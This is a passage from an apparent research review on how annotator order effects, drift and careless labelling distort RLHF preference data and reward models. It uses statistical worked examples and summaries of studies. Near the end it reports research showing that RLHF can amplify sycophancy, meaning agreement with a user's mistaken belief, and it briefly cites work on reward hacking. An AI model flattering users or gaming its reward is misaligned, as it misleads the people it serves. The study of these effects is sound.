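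Mathur and colleagues applied the model to four tasks from earlier crowdsourcing projects, using a logistic version for tasks with two possible answers. These are the results for workers who passed their quality checks:

| Task | Possible answers | Items per batch | β₁ | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one text follow from another? | True or false | 20 | −0.17 | Away from the last label |
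| Which of two events happened first? | One or the other | 10 | −0.57 | Away from the last label |
| How strong are the emotions in a headline? | Numerical scale | 10 | −0.01 | No clear effect |
| How well does a translation keep the meaning? | 100-point scale | 100 | 0.03 | Towards the last label |

The coefficients in the upper two rows are on a different scale from the others. A value of −0.57 means that giving one answer cut the odds of giving it again by about 43%. For translations, a score one standard deviation higher was followed by a score only 0.03 standard deviations higher. The link was much stronger, at 0.19, among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks.

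Autocorrelation is evidence of carryover only if the order of items is random. Suppose an annotator who is unaffected by earlier items judges 100 coding comparisons and then 100 requests for advice. She picks the longer response in 80% of the coding comparisons and 40% of the requests for advice, or 60% overall. After picking a longer response, she will pick the longer one again about 67% of the time. After picking a shorter one, she will pick the longer one only 50% of the time. These figures differ because neighbouring comparisons are alike, not because her last choice influences her next one. Shuffling the two kinds together would make both figures 60%.

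Including a reference label in the model helps, but it accounts only for the similarities between neighbours that the label captures. Shuffling the items gives better protection, and the projects that Mathur and colleagues studied did this when they built each batch. But everyone who worked on a batch saw the same order, as with the tweets, so the translation data contain only about 1,200 distinct pairs of neighbouring items, however many workers scored them. Some of those neighbours will be alike by chance.

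Even when the order is random, neighbouring scores can be similar without one translation influencing the score of the next. For example, a worker might be generous for 20 translations and then strict for the next 20. That would be a real change in judgement, but not a carryover effect.

Averaging over many workers should remove most of these individual swings. Mathur and colleagues compared the scores of translations that followed a high-scoring one with those that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations using one worker's scores and 0.12 using the average of 15 workers' scores. This favours real assimilation over changes in individual workers' moods, although chance similarities between neighbouring translations would also remain after averaging.

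Their remedy is to give each worker a separate random order, so a good translation might follow a terrible one for one worker and an excellent one for another. Each worker's score may still be biased, but the biases differ and tend to cancel in the average. This helps less with a comparison in a preference dataset if only one person labels it.

Random order may also make the work less pleasant. In *Paintings, Not Noise*, Knaeble, Nadj and Maedche (2024) changed the order of items in a labelling task for 176 crowd workers. Workers found the task more varied when the items were sorted by label than when they were in random order, and the researchers recommend giving labelling tasks some structure. They were mainly interested in motivation, so their findings don't show that a sorted queue is free of order effects.

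### First impressions and warm-up items

In *Intelligent Calibration for Bias Reduction in Sentiment Corpora Annotation Process*, Toker, Sarne and Schler (2024) tested how the first few items affect how people label the rest. Across 17 versions of an experiment, 1,640 people scored product reviews from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Scores were lower overall when the most positive reviews came first, and higher when the most negative ones did.

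That looks like contrast, but the researchers don't make clear whether they left the opening reviews out of the averages. If they did, arithmetic would explain part of the result. Suppose 20 reviews have an average score of 3, and the three most positive ones have an average of 4.8. Without those three, the average drops to about 2.7, even if nobody's judgement changes.

Their results on accuracy are more informative. In some versions, each person saw the reviews in a separate random order, so early and late positions had the same mix of reviews on average. The researchers measured error as the distance between a person's score and the average score that a separate group gave the same review. The error was 19% larger for the first five reviews than for the last five.

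A warm-up of three reviews reduced the average error over 15 food reviews from 0.58 points to 0.54 when the team chose the warm-up reviews at random, and to 0.47 when it selected them using a statistical model. However, the team kept adding participants until the differences were statistically significant, which makes false positives more likely and tends to exaggerate effects.

The translation data also suggest that people get used to the task as they work. For the better workers, the link between successive scores fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they were still working out how to use the scale at the start. Both results are the opposite of what we would expect if people were getting tired. Fifteen reviews are unlikely to tire anyone, though, so a longer session could begin with improvement and end with decline. A straight line fitted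 to all the positions might then show no trend.

### Forgetting a category and losing the story

Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, distinguish mistakes, which people make because they haven't yet learned a category, from slips, which they make even though they know it. Mistakes should become rarer as people see more examples, while slips should become more common when a category hasn't appeared for a while.

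The team arranged tweets about hurricanes into short sequences, each containing three tweets about people affected by the disaster. They rotated these three through the positions so that the hardest wasn't always last. In one schedule, two came early and the third came at the end, after a long gap. Annotators mislabelled the first 32% of the time, the second 18% and the third 48%. When the three were evenly spaced, the error rates were 13%, 25% and 18%.

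The rise to 48% (p = 0.03) is consistent with forgetting after a long gap, but it's based on 44 responses. The last tweet also came at the end of the task, so boredom could also explain the rise. In the evenly spaced schedule, the third tweet came near the end too, but errors didn't jump, which slightly favours forgetting over boredom. That schedule gives no clear sign of learning, since the average error for its first two positions was 19%, almost the same as for the third.

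In a smaller study by the same team, three students labelled a stream of 800 tweets. They recognised a category less often when more time had passed since its last appearance. This is weaker evidence because, although the order was partly random, rare categories have longer gaps and may also be harder to recognise. If forgetting matters, it could affect preference labelling when the guidelines contain a special rule for a rare type of question, such as medical questions that appear only once every hundred comparisons.

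Sometimes the original order contains information that annotators need. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues, 2019), crowd workers rated the emotion in 2,574 clips of people talking about their lives. Some heard a speaker's clips in their original order, while others heard clips from different speakers and recordings in random order.

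Workers rated how positive the speaker sounded at 5.37 on average when the clips came in their original order and 5.26 when they came in random order. Ratings in the original order were also closer to the speakers' ratings of their own emotions. But workers agreed with one another slightly more in random order, so more agreement between annotators doesn't always mean more accurate labels.

The researchers changed the order on purpose, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order, because only the workers who heard the clips in sequence could follow the speaker's story. The same problem would arise in preference labelling if a project shuffled the turns of a conversation without showing annotators the earlier turns. A project can avoid this by shuffling whole conversations or by including the earlier turns with each comparison.

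### Would the same effects appear in pairwise choices?

Most of these studies asked people to judge one item at a time. In a pairwise choice, the annotator can compare the two responses with each other, so the previous item may matter less. If an excellent answer in the previous comparison makes both current responses look worse by the same amount, the shift cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between their scores, whereas a rating of either response on its own would fall. *Analysis of Pleasantness Evoked by Various Airborne Ultrasound Tactile Stimuli* (2023), a study of sensations on the skin, mentions lower sensitivity to earlier stimuli as an advantage of its comparison method. The claim is plausible, but it holds only for influences that affect both responses equally.

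An earlier item could instead change what the annotator values. Suppose one response is more detailed, and the extra detail adds 0.5 to its Bradley–Terry score. If the two responses are otherwise equal, she will choose the more detailed one 62% of the time. If a run of padded answers leaves her irritated by detail, so that it subtracts 0.2 instead, she will choose that response only 45% of the time. This shift doesn't cancel out, because it affects one response more than the other. The case may also be more realistic, since the responses in a preference pair often differ in length, caution or formality.

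Many labelling forms, including Meta's for Llama 2, also ask how much better the preferred response is. That part of the label is a rating, even though the annotator is comparing two responses. After a pair in which one response is far worse than the other, a moderate difference in the next pair may seem negligible. Contrast could therefore change the strength of a preference, or turn a weak preference into a tie, without reversing it.

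People may also avoid choosing the same side too many times in a row. Of the crowdsourced tasks, deciding which of two events happened first is the most similar to a pairwise choice, and its answers had the strongest tendency to alternate. If an equally strong tendency applied to left and right, an annotator facing two equally good responses would choose the left one about 43% of the time after choosing left and 57% after choosing right.

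If the software assigns sides at random, this habit adds noise but hardly favours either response. For example, if the better response leads by 1 on the Bradley–Terry scale, annotators normally choose it 73.1% of the time. The habit would raise this to 78.3% when the better response is on the favoured side and lower it to 67.2% when it's on the other. With random assignment, the average is 72.7%, almost the same as without the habit.

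*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies people's pairwise choices between sequences of actions and concludes that human feedback reflects the interface as well as underlying preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators may construct a preference on the spot, especially when a task is ambiguous or involves values, and that the order of presentation can affect the result. If so, order effects should be strongest for close comparisons, where annotators have no firm view. This prediction comes from research on other kinds of judgement, not on labelling queues.

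No published experiment seems to test whether the order of comparisons in a queue changes people's choices between AI responses. The term "order bias" can refer instead to the order of the two responses within a pair, as it does in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023), which tested for it by showing people 15 pairs and the same 15 pairs with the responses swapped.

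*LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark for advertising in chatbot answers, comes closer. Twelve students and researchers compared pairs of responses that placed the same advertisement differently. The software shuffled each participant's comparisons, randomised which response appeared on the left, and kept the same advertised product or company from appearing in consecutive questions. These are sensible precautions against carryover, but they were not used to test the effect of order.

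## Labelling records: batches, repeated items and inconsistent preferences

Many labelling projects keep a log of who labelled what and when, and some ask the same person to judge a few items twice. Researchers have used these records to follow annotators over hours or weeks without running an experiment on order.

### A sentiment corpus in which agreement fell

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After training on 65 of the tweets, each student labelled all the others in seven batches of 500.

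The team measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which allows for lucky matches by assuming that a guesser would pick each of the k labels equally often:

κ = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, with the steepest drop between the fourth batch (0.82) and the fifth (0.64). With five labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end.

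Runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches, although only two of the three students showed a consistent trend. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as "autopilot", with the students repeating labels without thinking much about each tweet. They suggest that reduced engagement explains both the longer runs and the lower agreement.

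Haste alone doesn't explain the change in agreement. The students sped up, from about 20 seconds per label in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but the largest speed-up came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. They also spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about.

### Could the tweets have changed instead?

Abdulmumin and colleagues don't say how they divided the tweets into batches or how common each label was in each batch. They did find that agreement hardly varied with tweet length and was the same whether language-identification software ranked Setswana first or second. Agreement also fell in parallel in both language groups, so a growing share of tweets in a related language can't explain the decline.

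However, neither feature measures how clear a tweet's sentiment is. Most disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", which the team says are hard to tell apart in Setswana political commentary because it is often indirect or ironic. If the later batches contained more such commentary, agreement would have fallen even if the annotators were as careful as before.

A change in the mix of tweets could also lengthen the runs. If tweets come in random order and label i has share pᵢ, the average run has length

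1 / (1 − Σ pᵢ²),

because two neighbouring tweets have different labels with probability 1 − Σ pᵢ². The table applies this to three mixes. The middle one is the mix in the final dataset, and the other two are invented.

| Positive, negative, neutral | Average run | Runs of five or more per 500 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.50 | 4 |
| 15%, 42%, 43% | 1.62 | 8 |
| 5%, 45%, 50% | 1.83 | 13 |

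A shortage of positive tweets in the later batches could therefore produce most of the reported rise even if every student stayed alert. The starting point is also unreliable, because 65 tweets are too few to measure run length precisely. With the final dataset's mix, the average run length for 65 tweets would often fall anywhere between 1.5 and 1.8 by chance.

The autopilot explanation could still be right, and outsiders may be able to test it. The released dataset, Data Science for Social Impact's *setswana-sentiment*, has 3,555 tweets with metadata for each annotator. If one student called five tweets in a row neutral and the other two students did too, the tweets probably explain the run. If the other two saw clear differences among the five, autopilot becomes more likely.

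The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last labels for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other, and 0.65 for the 2,148 tweets whose labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues therefore recommend that annotators label each batch within a short window.

But these gaps grew from batch to batch, from an average of less than a day in the first two batches to more than 20 days in the seventh. Whatever lowered agreement in the later batches would therefore also make long gaps look harmful. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help to separate the effect of the gap from that of the batch.

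Three people who label the same tweet within a minute of one another, hundreds of times, may also have been working together. The software hid their labels from one another, but they could have talked. If they did, agreement in the early batches would overstate how consistently they judged, and part of the decline in agreement would only reflect that they had stopped talking.

The team also points out that the fifth batch coincided with tests and assignment deadlines. They expect the same tweets would get much higher agreement on a better schedule. This is plausible, but the seven batches contained no repeated tweets to test it with. The team recommends that future projects relabel a small fixed set of tweets at the start of each batch.

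### Hidden repeats in a random order

Hidden repeats check whether a person gives an item the same label when they see it again. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) combined hidden repeats with random ordering in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers on natural language processing. Two annotators judged whether each of 1,000 uses annoyed them, without knowing which papers the uses came from. The annotators labelled two batches of 500 on different days, and each saw the items in a separate random order.

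In each batch, the software took 40 items from early in an annotator's order and showed them again later under new identifiers. The first annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats, and the second to 67.

The number of changed labels shows how inconsistent an annotator is, and the direction of the changes can reveal drift. If the task made people more irritable, more labels should change to "annoying" than away from it. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, so there was no sign of a consistent shift. The second changed two to "annoying" and none away from it, which is too few to interpret. Most of the other changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure".

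Eighty repeats are enough to detect only a large drift. For the first annotator, the margin of error on the net change is about 6 or 7 percentage points either way, which is large given that this annotator found only about 11% of the uses from 2026 papers annoying.

Because the order was random, a steep trend across all the items in a batch would also be good evidence that an annotator's judgement had changed. The second annotator seemed to become more easily annoyed over the whole task, with estimated odds of an "annoying" label about 2.5 times as high at the end as at the start (p = 0.07). But this rise came from a jump between the batches, from 5.6% of the 2026 uses labelled annoying in the first to 10.0% in the second, with no clear trend within either.

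The rate jumped between the two batches but did not rise within either, as it should have if each item had added a little irritation. The jump points to something that differed between the two days. A simple trend line would have suggested instead that the annotator's irritation built up gradually. Both annotators are authors of the paper and labelled the second batch after the team had analysed the first, so they may have become more alert to certain uses.

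The order was random within each batch, but the batches themselves differed. The first had more uses from 2019 papers, and only it included uses from papers that relied on the phrase especially heavily. The 5.6% and 10.0% figures exclude both groups. The remaining 2026 uses came from the same three sources in almost the same proportions in each batch, so a change in material is an unlikely explanation. Chance is harder to rule out, because a gap this large would appear about one time in 20 even if nothing had changed.

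The hidden repeats can't show what caused the jump, because each repeat was in the same batch as the original. Labelling the same item on the first day and again on the second would have tested the cause directly.

The first annotator reported growing more annoyed by the phrase, but marked almost the same share of 2026 uses as annoying in the two batches (11.5% and 11.6%). In a later set of items, the first annotator's share for 2026 uses rose to 17.9%, while the second's fell to 5.0%. Both judged the same items, so more annoying material is an unlikely explanation for the rise. However, the two rarely agreed on which uses were annoying, so they may have been reacting to different features of the text.

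### Individual trends that an average can hide

Known correct answers can also help distinguish a change in the annotator from a change in the items. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examines CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which each person classified 200 images in sequence, with attention checks in between. Annotators averaged 94.9% accuracy. One annotator, who passed only 6 of the 10 attention checks, was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

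A cluster of hard images is unlikely to explain the first person's sharp drop in accuracy, since people labelled most images correctly. But the study selected annotators with clear drift to simulate it, so these examples don't show how common drift is.

Average accuracy across annotators can hide a large drop in a few people's accuracy. If one annotator in 20 drops from 100% accuracy to 60% while the others stay the same, the average falls by only 2 percentage points. Accuracy is harder to check for preference labels, because many comparisons have no correct answer.

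### Repeating labels after days or weeks

Direct evidence on repeated preference labels is scarce. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how people want AI systems to use remembered information, ten participants judged some comparisons again after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". Stronger preferences would be expected to be more consistent, but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

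A 32% rate of changed labels doesn't mean that people's preferences changed. The Bradley–Terry model treats each choice as partly random. If an annotator picks the higher-scoring response with probability p each time, and ties are ignored, the two labels match with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If an annotator has a 0.8 probability of choosing one particular response each time they see a pair, two independent labels of that pair match 68% of the time. An annotator with stable preferences could therefore produce the observed inconsistency. Evidence of drift would have to come from the direction of the changes, such as a consistent move towards shorter responses.

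Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran found similar instability in hate speech labels in an earlier study, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023). They asked German speakers who were fluent in English to label 96 texts as hateful or not, then again two to eight weeks later. Half the repeats were translations into the other language. The 22 people who passed every attention check gave the same label 74.5% of the time on average. Translation doesn't seem to explain the changes, as agreement was slightly lower when the language stayed the same (72.3%) than when it changed (76.9%).

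Individual agreement ranged from 20.0% to 91.6%. Random guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so the person at 20.0% must have reversed most of their answers. They may have misread the options, whose order varied between items. Without this person, the average would be about 77%.

Agreement didn't seem to fall further as the delay grew from two weeks to eight, although there were few data points. If people's standards had drifted steadily, longer delays should have produced more changes, so random variation fits these results better. Standards could also have shifted within the first two weeks and then settled. The majority label for each text was more stable than individual labels, matching 88.4% of the time. This also fits random variation, which tends to cancel in a majority vote.

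The layout of a repeated item can also affect how consistent an annotator appears. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs of AI responses after a delay with their sides reversed, and reports that people's ratings of how similar the responses were stayed highly stable. Swapping sides should make little difference to similarity ratings, but in a preference task it could make an annotator who consistently favours the left side look inconsistent.

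### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two datasets that weren't designed to measure it. PRISM contains people's scores for chatbot responses. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains ratings from 0 to 100 of how harmful prompts are, rather than pairwise preference labels.

Two similar prompts rated by the same person counted as an inconsistent pair if their scores differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, the figure was 20% in the main analysis but 55% in an appendix that covers far more pairs, so the estimate depends heavily on which pairs are included.

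In 44 PRISM cases, the prompt, response and model were identical but the scores differed. One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Scores for the same text can therefore vary widely, although the preceding conversation may have differed. Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because the scores disagreed, and didn't examine whether later scores tended to be higher or lower.

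Their best-known results use a different measure, which compares a person's ratings of different prompts on the same harm theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within a theme / average variance of equally large random sets of that person's ratings.

A low ratio means the person rated prompts within a theme more alike than prompts chosen at random. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a sign of stable preferences, but it could also mean the person overlooks real differences. Suppose one annotator rates five self-harm prompts 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 because they range from mild to severe, while another rates them 80, 90, 90, 100 and 100. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 1,000, the ratios are 0.8 and about 0.06. By this measure, the first annotator is much less consistent, even if they would give the same ratings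 again.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out annotators with high ratios flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. They also report that it moved mean ratings by 13.2 points, but their detailed results give that figure as the gap between annotators below and above the median ratio, with the more consistent half giving higher harm ratings. If the halves are equal in size, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

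The flipped classifications are also hard to interpret. In an appendix, the team simulates majority votes by five annotators. Compared with drawing voters from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped the classification of 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The choice of annotators matters for some prompts, but this doesn't show that the more consistent half is right.

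None of these results shows an order effect. The inconsistency ratio does not use the timing of the ratings, so it would be the same if the person had given the same ratings in any other order.

### Ranking the records

The table ranks the records by how well they separate changed judgement from changed material, from best to worst.

| Record | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
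|---|---|---|
| Zamaraeva and colleagues, within a batch | Person and item for repeats; average mix of items along the queue | Random variation |
| Abercrombie and colleagues, same-language repeats | Person and text | Random variation; misread options |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Person and comparison | Random variation, with only ten people |
| *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* | Person and task | Harder images late in the session; selection of unusual annotators |
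| Abdulmumin and colleagues | The three annotators | Different tweets; less contact between annotators |
| Ghafouri and colleagues, inconsistency ratio | Person and broad theme | Real differences between prompts |

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is the only record here that repeats preference labelling, but its agreement rates don't show whether the labels changed in a consistent direction or whether position in a session affected them.

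## Models of how order effects reach the reward model

Few labelling records can show what caused a trend, but a project can still calculate how each possible cause would affect its reward model. If only the mix of comparisons changed, the labels are sound and the main risk is correcting them unnecessarily. Random carelessness mostly shrinks the differences between scores. A shift in one direction, such as a growing preference for long answers, does more harm because collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't remove it.

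### Correct labels in an uneven order

Each label adds one term to the reward model's training loss, so changing only the order of the comparisons changes neither the total loss nor the fitted scores. According to research reviewed in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), fitting by maximum likelihood (picking the scores that make the observed labels most probable) recovers the true scores when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

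The project's response to the trend causes the harm. Suppose annotators judge 1,000 coding comparisons and then 1,000 advice comparisons, each between a detailed response and a brief one that are otherwise equally good. They choose the detailed response in 70% of the coding comparisons and 40% of the advice comparisons. The project wrongly attributes the drop to tiredness and discards 800 of the advice labels.

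If the reward model learns a separate value of detail for each kind of prompt, both estimates remain unbiased, but the one for advice now depends on 200 labels instead of 1,000, so its standard error more than doubles. If the model instead learns one value of detail for all prompts, the estimate shifts. Detailed responses are preferred in 55% of the full dataset, which gives them a bonus of 0.20. They are preferred in 65% of the remaining labels, which raises the bonus to 0.62. Keeping all the advice labels but giving each a fifth of the usual weight would also produce a bonus of 0.62. Real reward models probably fall between these two extremes.

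Comparisons that annotators never finish can distort the scores in the same way. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026), which is not about labelling queues, warns that estimates can be biased when some comparisons are more likely to be observed than others. It corrects for this with inverse probability weighting, which divides each observed comparison's weight by its chance of being observed. In the example, each remaining advice label would count five times, which brings the overall preference for detail back to 55%. The method can't correct for a kind of comparison that nobody completed, and it only works if the project knows what made completion more or less likely.

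Filtering labels by the annotator's answer is riskier than filtering by position, because it changes the average even within a single kind of comparison. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 75% of the time, and the project deletes half the votes for B as probable mistakes. A then wins 86% of the remaining votes, and the fitted score difference rises from 1.10 to 1.79. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts attract more disagreement. Filtering out disagreement as carelessness will therefore tend to remove hard comparisons and make people's preferences look firmer than they are.

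### Careless choices

Now suppose annotators really do become careless and choose at random in 20% of comparisons. If the software randomises the sides, even someone who always clicks the left response has an equal chance of picking either one. A response that attentive annotators prefer 75% of the time will win

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.70,

or 70% of the time. The fitted score difference is the logarithm of the odds, so it falls from ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 to ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. The better response still has the higher score.

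If sides were not randomized and careless annotators always clicked left, the better response would win 80% of the time if it was always on the left, but only 60% if it was always on the right.

The scores also don't all shrink in proportion:

| Better response wins, attentive annotators | Better response wins, 20% random choices | Score difference, attentive | Score difference, 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
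| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

If a fifth of choices are random, no response can win more than 90% of the time, so no fitted difference can exceed 2.20. The reward model then distinguishes much less between a poor response and a terrible one.

Another way to model noise is to divide every true score difference by a "temperature". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of doubling the temperature, which halves every difference and lowers the rate of correct labels from 90% to 75%. A developer could undo this by doubling all the scores, but that wouldn't work for the differences in the table, because the large ones have shrunk by a larger factor than the small ones.

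Correcting for careless choices when fitting the reward model helps if the developer knows how common they are. Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of choices were random. If the real figure were 20%, their correction would give a reward difference of 0.96 in the 75% case, still short of the true 1.10. Even if the correction used the right figure, a project would need about 1.75 times as many labels to estimate the 75% as precisely as it could with no random choices.

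Experiments suggest that reward models tolerate a lot of random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that performance held up until 30–40% of the labels had been reversed, though the models' confidence changed. Because a random choice matches the original label half the time, reversing 30–40% of labels is equivalent to replacing 60–80% of them with random choices. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels differed from their noise-free versions. The scaling trend under study persisted, though the paper suggests that more labels may be needed to average out the noise.

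Rankings are more fragile when many models have nearly equal scores, because small changes are enough to reorder them. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024), replacing 10% of the votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset with random ones moved two of the three models examined by five places.

Careless choices can also make the reward model favour one quality over another if the schedule concentrates them on certain comparisons. Suppose annotators judge pairs that differ in accuracy early in the session, when they are attentive, and pairs that differ in friendliness late, when 20% of their choices are random. Attentive annotators would choose the more accurate response 75% of the time, and the friendlier response just as often. The reward model learns a bonus of 1.10 for accuracy but only 0.85 for friendliness. Given a choice between an accurate, curt response and a friendly,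 inaccurate one, it predicts that people will choose the accurate one 56% of the time, instead of the 50% it would predict if annotators had been attentive throughout.

### A shift in one direction

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a simple model of how a consistent shift survives averaging. Let p₀ be the usual probability that annotators prefer a certain response, f the fraction of labels made under altered conditions, and δ the change in probability under those conditions. The average probability across all labels is

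(1 − f)·p₀ + f·(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ.

If a fifth of the labels shift by 15 percentage points, the average shifts by 3 points. Collecting ten times as many labels under the same conditions leaves the shift at 3 points.

A reward model that fits these labels exactly will change the score difference between the two responses by

Δr = ln[(p₀ + fδ) / (1 − p₀ − fδ)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)].

Raising a response's preference rate from 50% to 53% changes the reward difference, Δr, by about 0.12. The same 3-point increase from 90% would change Δr by 0.39, although annotators may be harder to sway when one response is clearly better.

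The developer then trains the language model to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. If the penalty has strength λ and training reaches the ideal solution, the odds of producing the favoured response instead of the other change by a factor of

exp(Δr/λ).

With λ = 1, a Δr of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 1.13. If the two responses would otherwise have been equally likely, the favoured one appears 53% of the time, the same bias as in the labels. A weaker penalty can amplify this bias. With λ = 0.1, the factor is 3.3 and the favoured response appears 77% of the time.

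Random carelessness does much less damage at this stage. With λ = 0.1 and two responses that were equally likely at first, a score difference of 1.10 makes the better response about 59,000 times as likely as the worse one. If carelessness shrinks the difference to 0.85, the better response is still about 4,800 times as likely, so the model almost never produces the worse one.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse a similar process for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They show that a reward gap between agreeing and correcting can come only from pairs with one response that agrees and one that corrects. By the same reasoning, if labellers favour longer responses late in a session, this can create a reward for length only through pairs whose responses differ in length.

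The strength of each preference matters as well as the number of wins. Suppose a response with some trait wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. It wins 54% of the time overall, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.09. A Bradley–Terry reward model that fits these pairs exactly would score responses with the trait slightly lower, on average, than those without it.

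Shapira and colleagues also tested whether optimising against such a gap changes behaviour. For each of a set of prompts containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several responses and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the rest. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies a reward gap, but it doesn't show what caused the gap.

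The argument about annotators' states is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose their values for f and δ as illustrations and measured no effect. They focus mainly on distress, and suspect that annotators under prolonged strain come to favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. Most of their evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and position in a queue is at best a rough proxy for such strain. Their arithmetic would apply equally to a late-session taste for long answers, if annotators develop one.

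A standard accuracy test could miss such a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that developers usually check a reward model against labels held back from training. If the same annotators made those labels under the same conditions, a reward model that has learned their bias will look more accurate.

### Annotators who shift together

Annotators who share a vendor, a schedule or a type of material may change in similar ways. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how far labels within such a group vary together. It is 0 if they vary independently and 1 if they always move together. For a group of n people who each give one label, correlation multiplies the variance of the group's average by the design effect:

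1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The 1 is the variance a label would contribute if it were independent. The other term is the extra variance from its correlation with each of the n − 1 other labels.

In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 20.9, so the 1,000 annotators give about as much precision as 48 independent ones. For a preference near 50%, the standard error rises from 1.6 percentage points to 7.2. Adding people to the same five groups hardly helps, because with this ρ the precision cannot exceed that of 50 independent annotators.

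Correlation doesn't change the average shift fδ, because the average of a sum depends only on the averages of its parts. But it does make an expected shift of 3 points much harder to distinguish from chance.

The loss of precision still matters to a developer who trains on a single dataset. If all the annotators at one vendor happen to favour long answers during the month they label the data, the reward model learns to favour them too, even if this preference would average out over many datasets from different vendors. Researchers have not directly measured the correlation among RLHF annotators, so these figures show only how large the problem could be.

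### A shift that mostly cancels out

On Chatbot Arena, votes rejecting both responses became more common over time, but this shift in judgement hardly affected which response people preferred. Visitors can vote for either response, call a tie, or say that both are bad. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The overall average share was 17.1%.

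A changing group of voters can't explain all of this, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voter identifiers. Controlling for prompt language, difficulty and content barely reduced the trend. But the log contains no prompt text, so some of the rise could still come from harder questions.

"Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the period in 2024, but when people did choose one of the two responses, they picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start (the 95% interval for the change is −1.9 to 1.9 points). The Bradley–Terry model would predict this if people's standards rose equally for both responses.

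A shared shift can still change the fitted scores because of how ties are counted. Chen and colleagues count a "both are bad" vote as half a win for each model when they estimate ratings. If the stronger model wins two thirds of the decisive votes, and decisive votes fall from 70% to 55% of the total, its overall win rate falls from 61.7% to 59.2% and the score difference shrinks from 0.48 to 0.37. If a reward model were trained with ties counted this way, its score differences would shrink in the same way.

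Chen and colleagues also tested for carryover and found that seeing a stronger model in the previous comparison didn't make a voter more likely to reject both responses in the next one. The test is useful because the platform, not the voter, selected the earlier models. But it measured only rejections, so carryover could still affect which response people prefer.

### When one model's responses always come later

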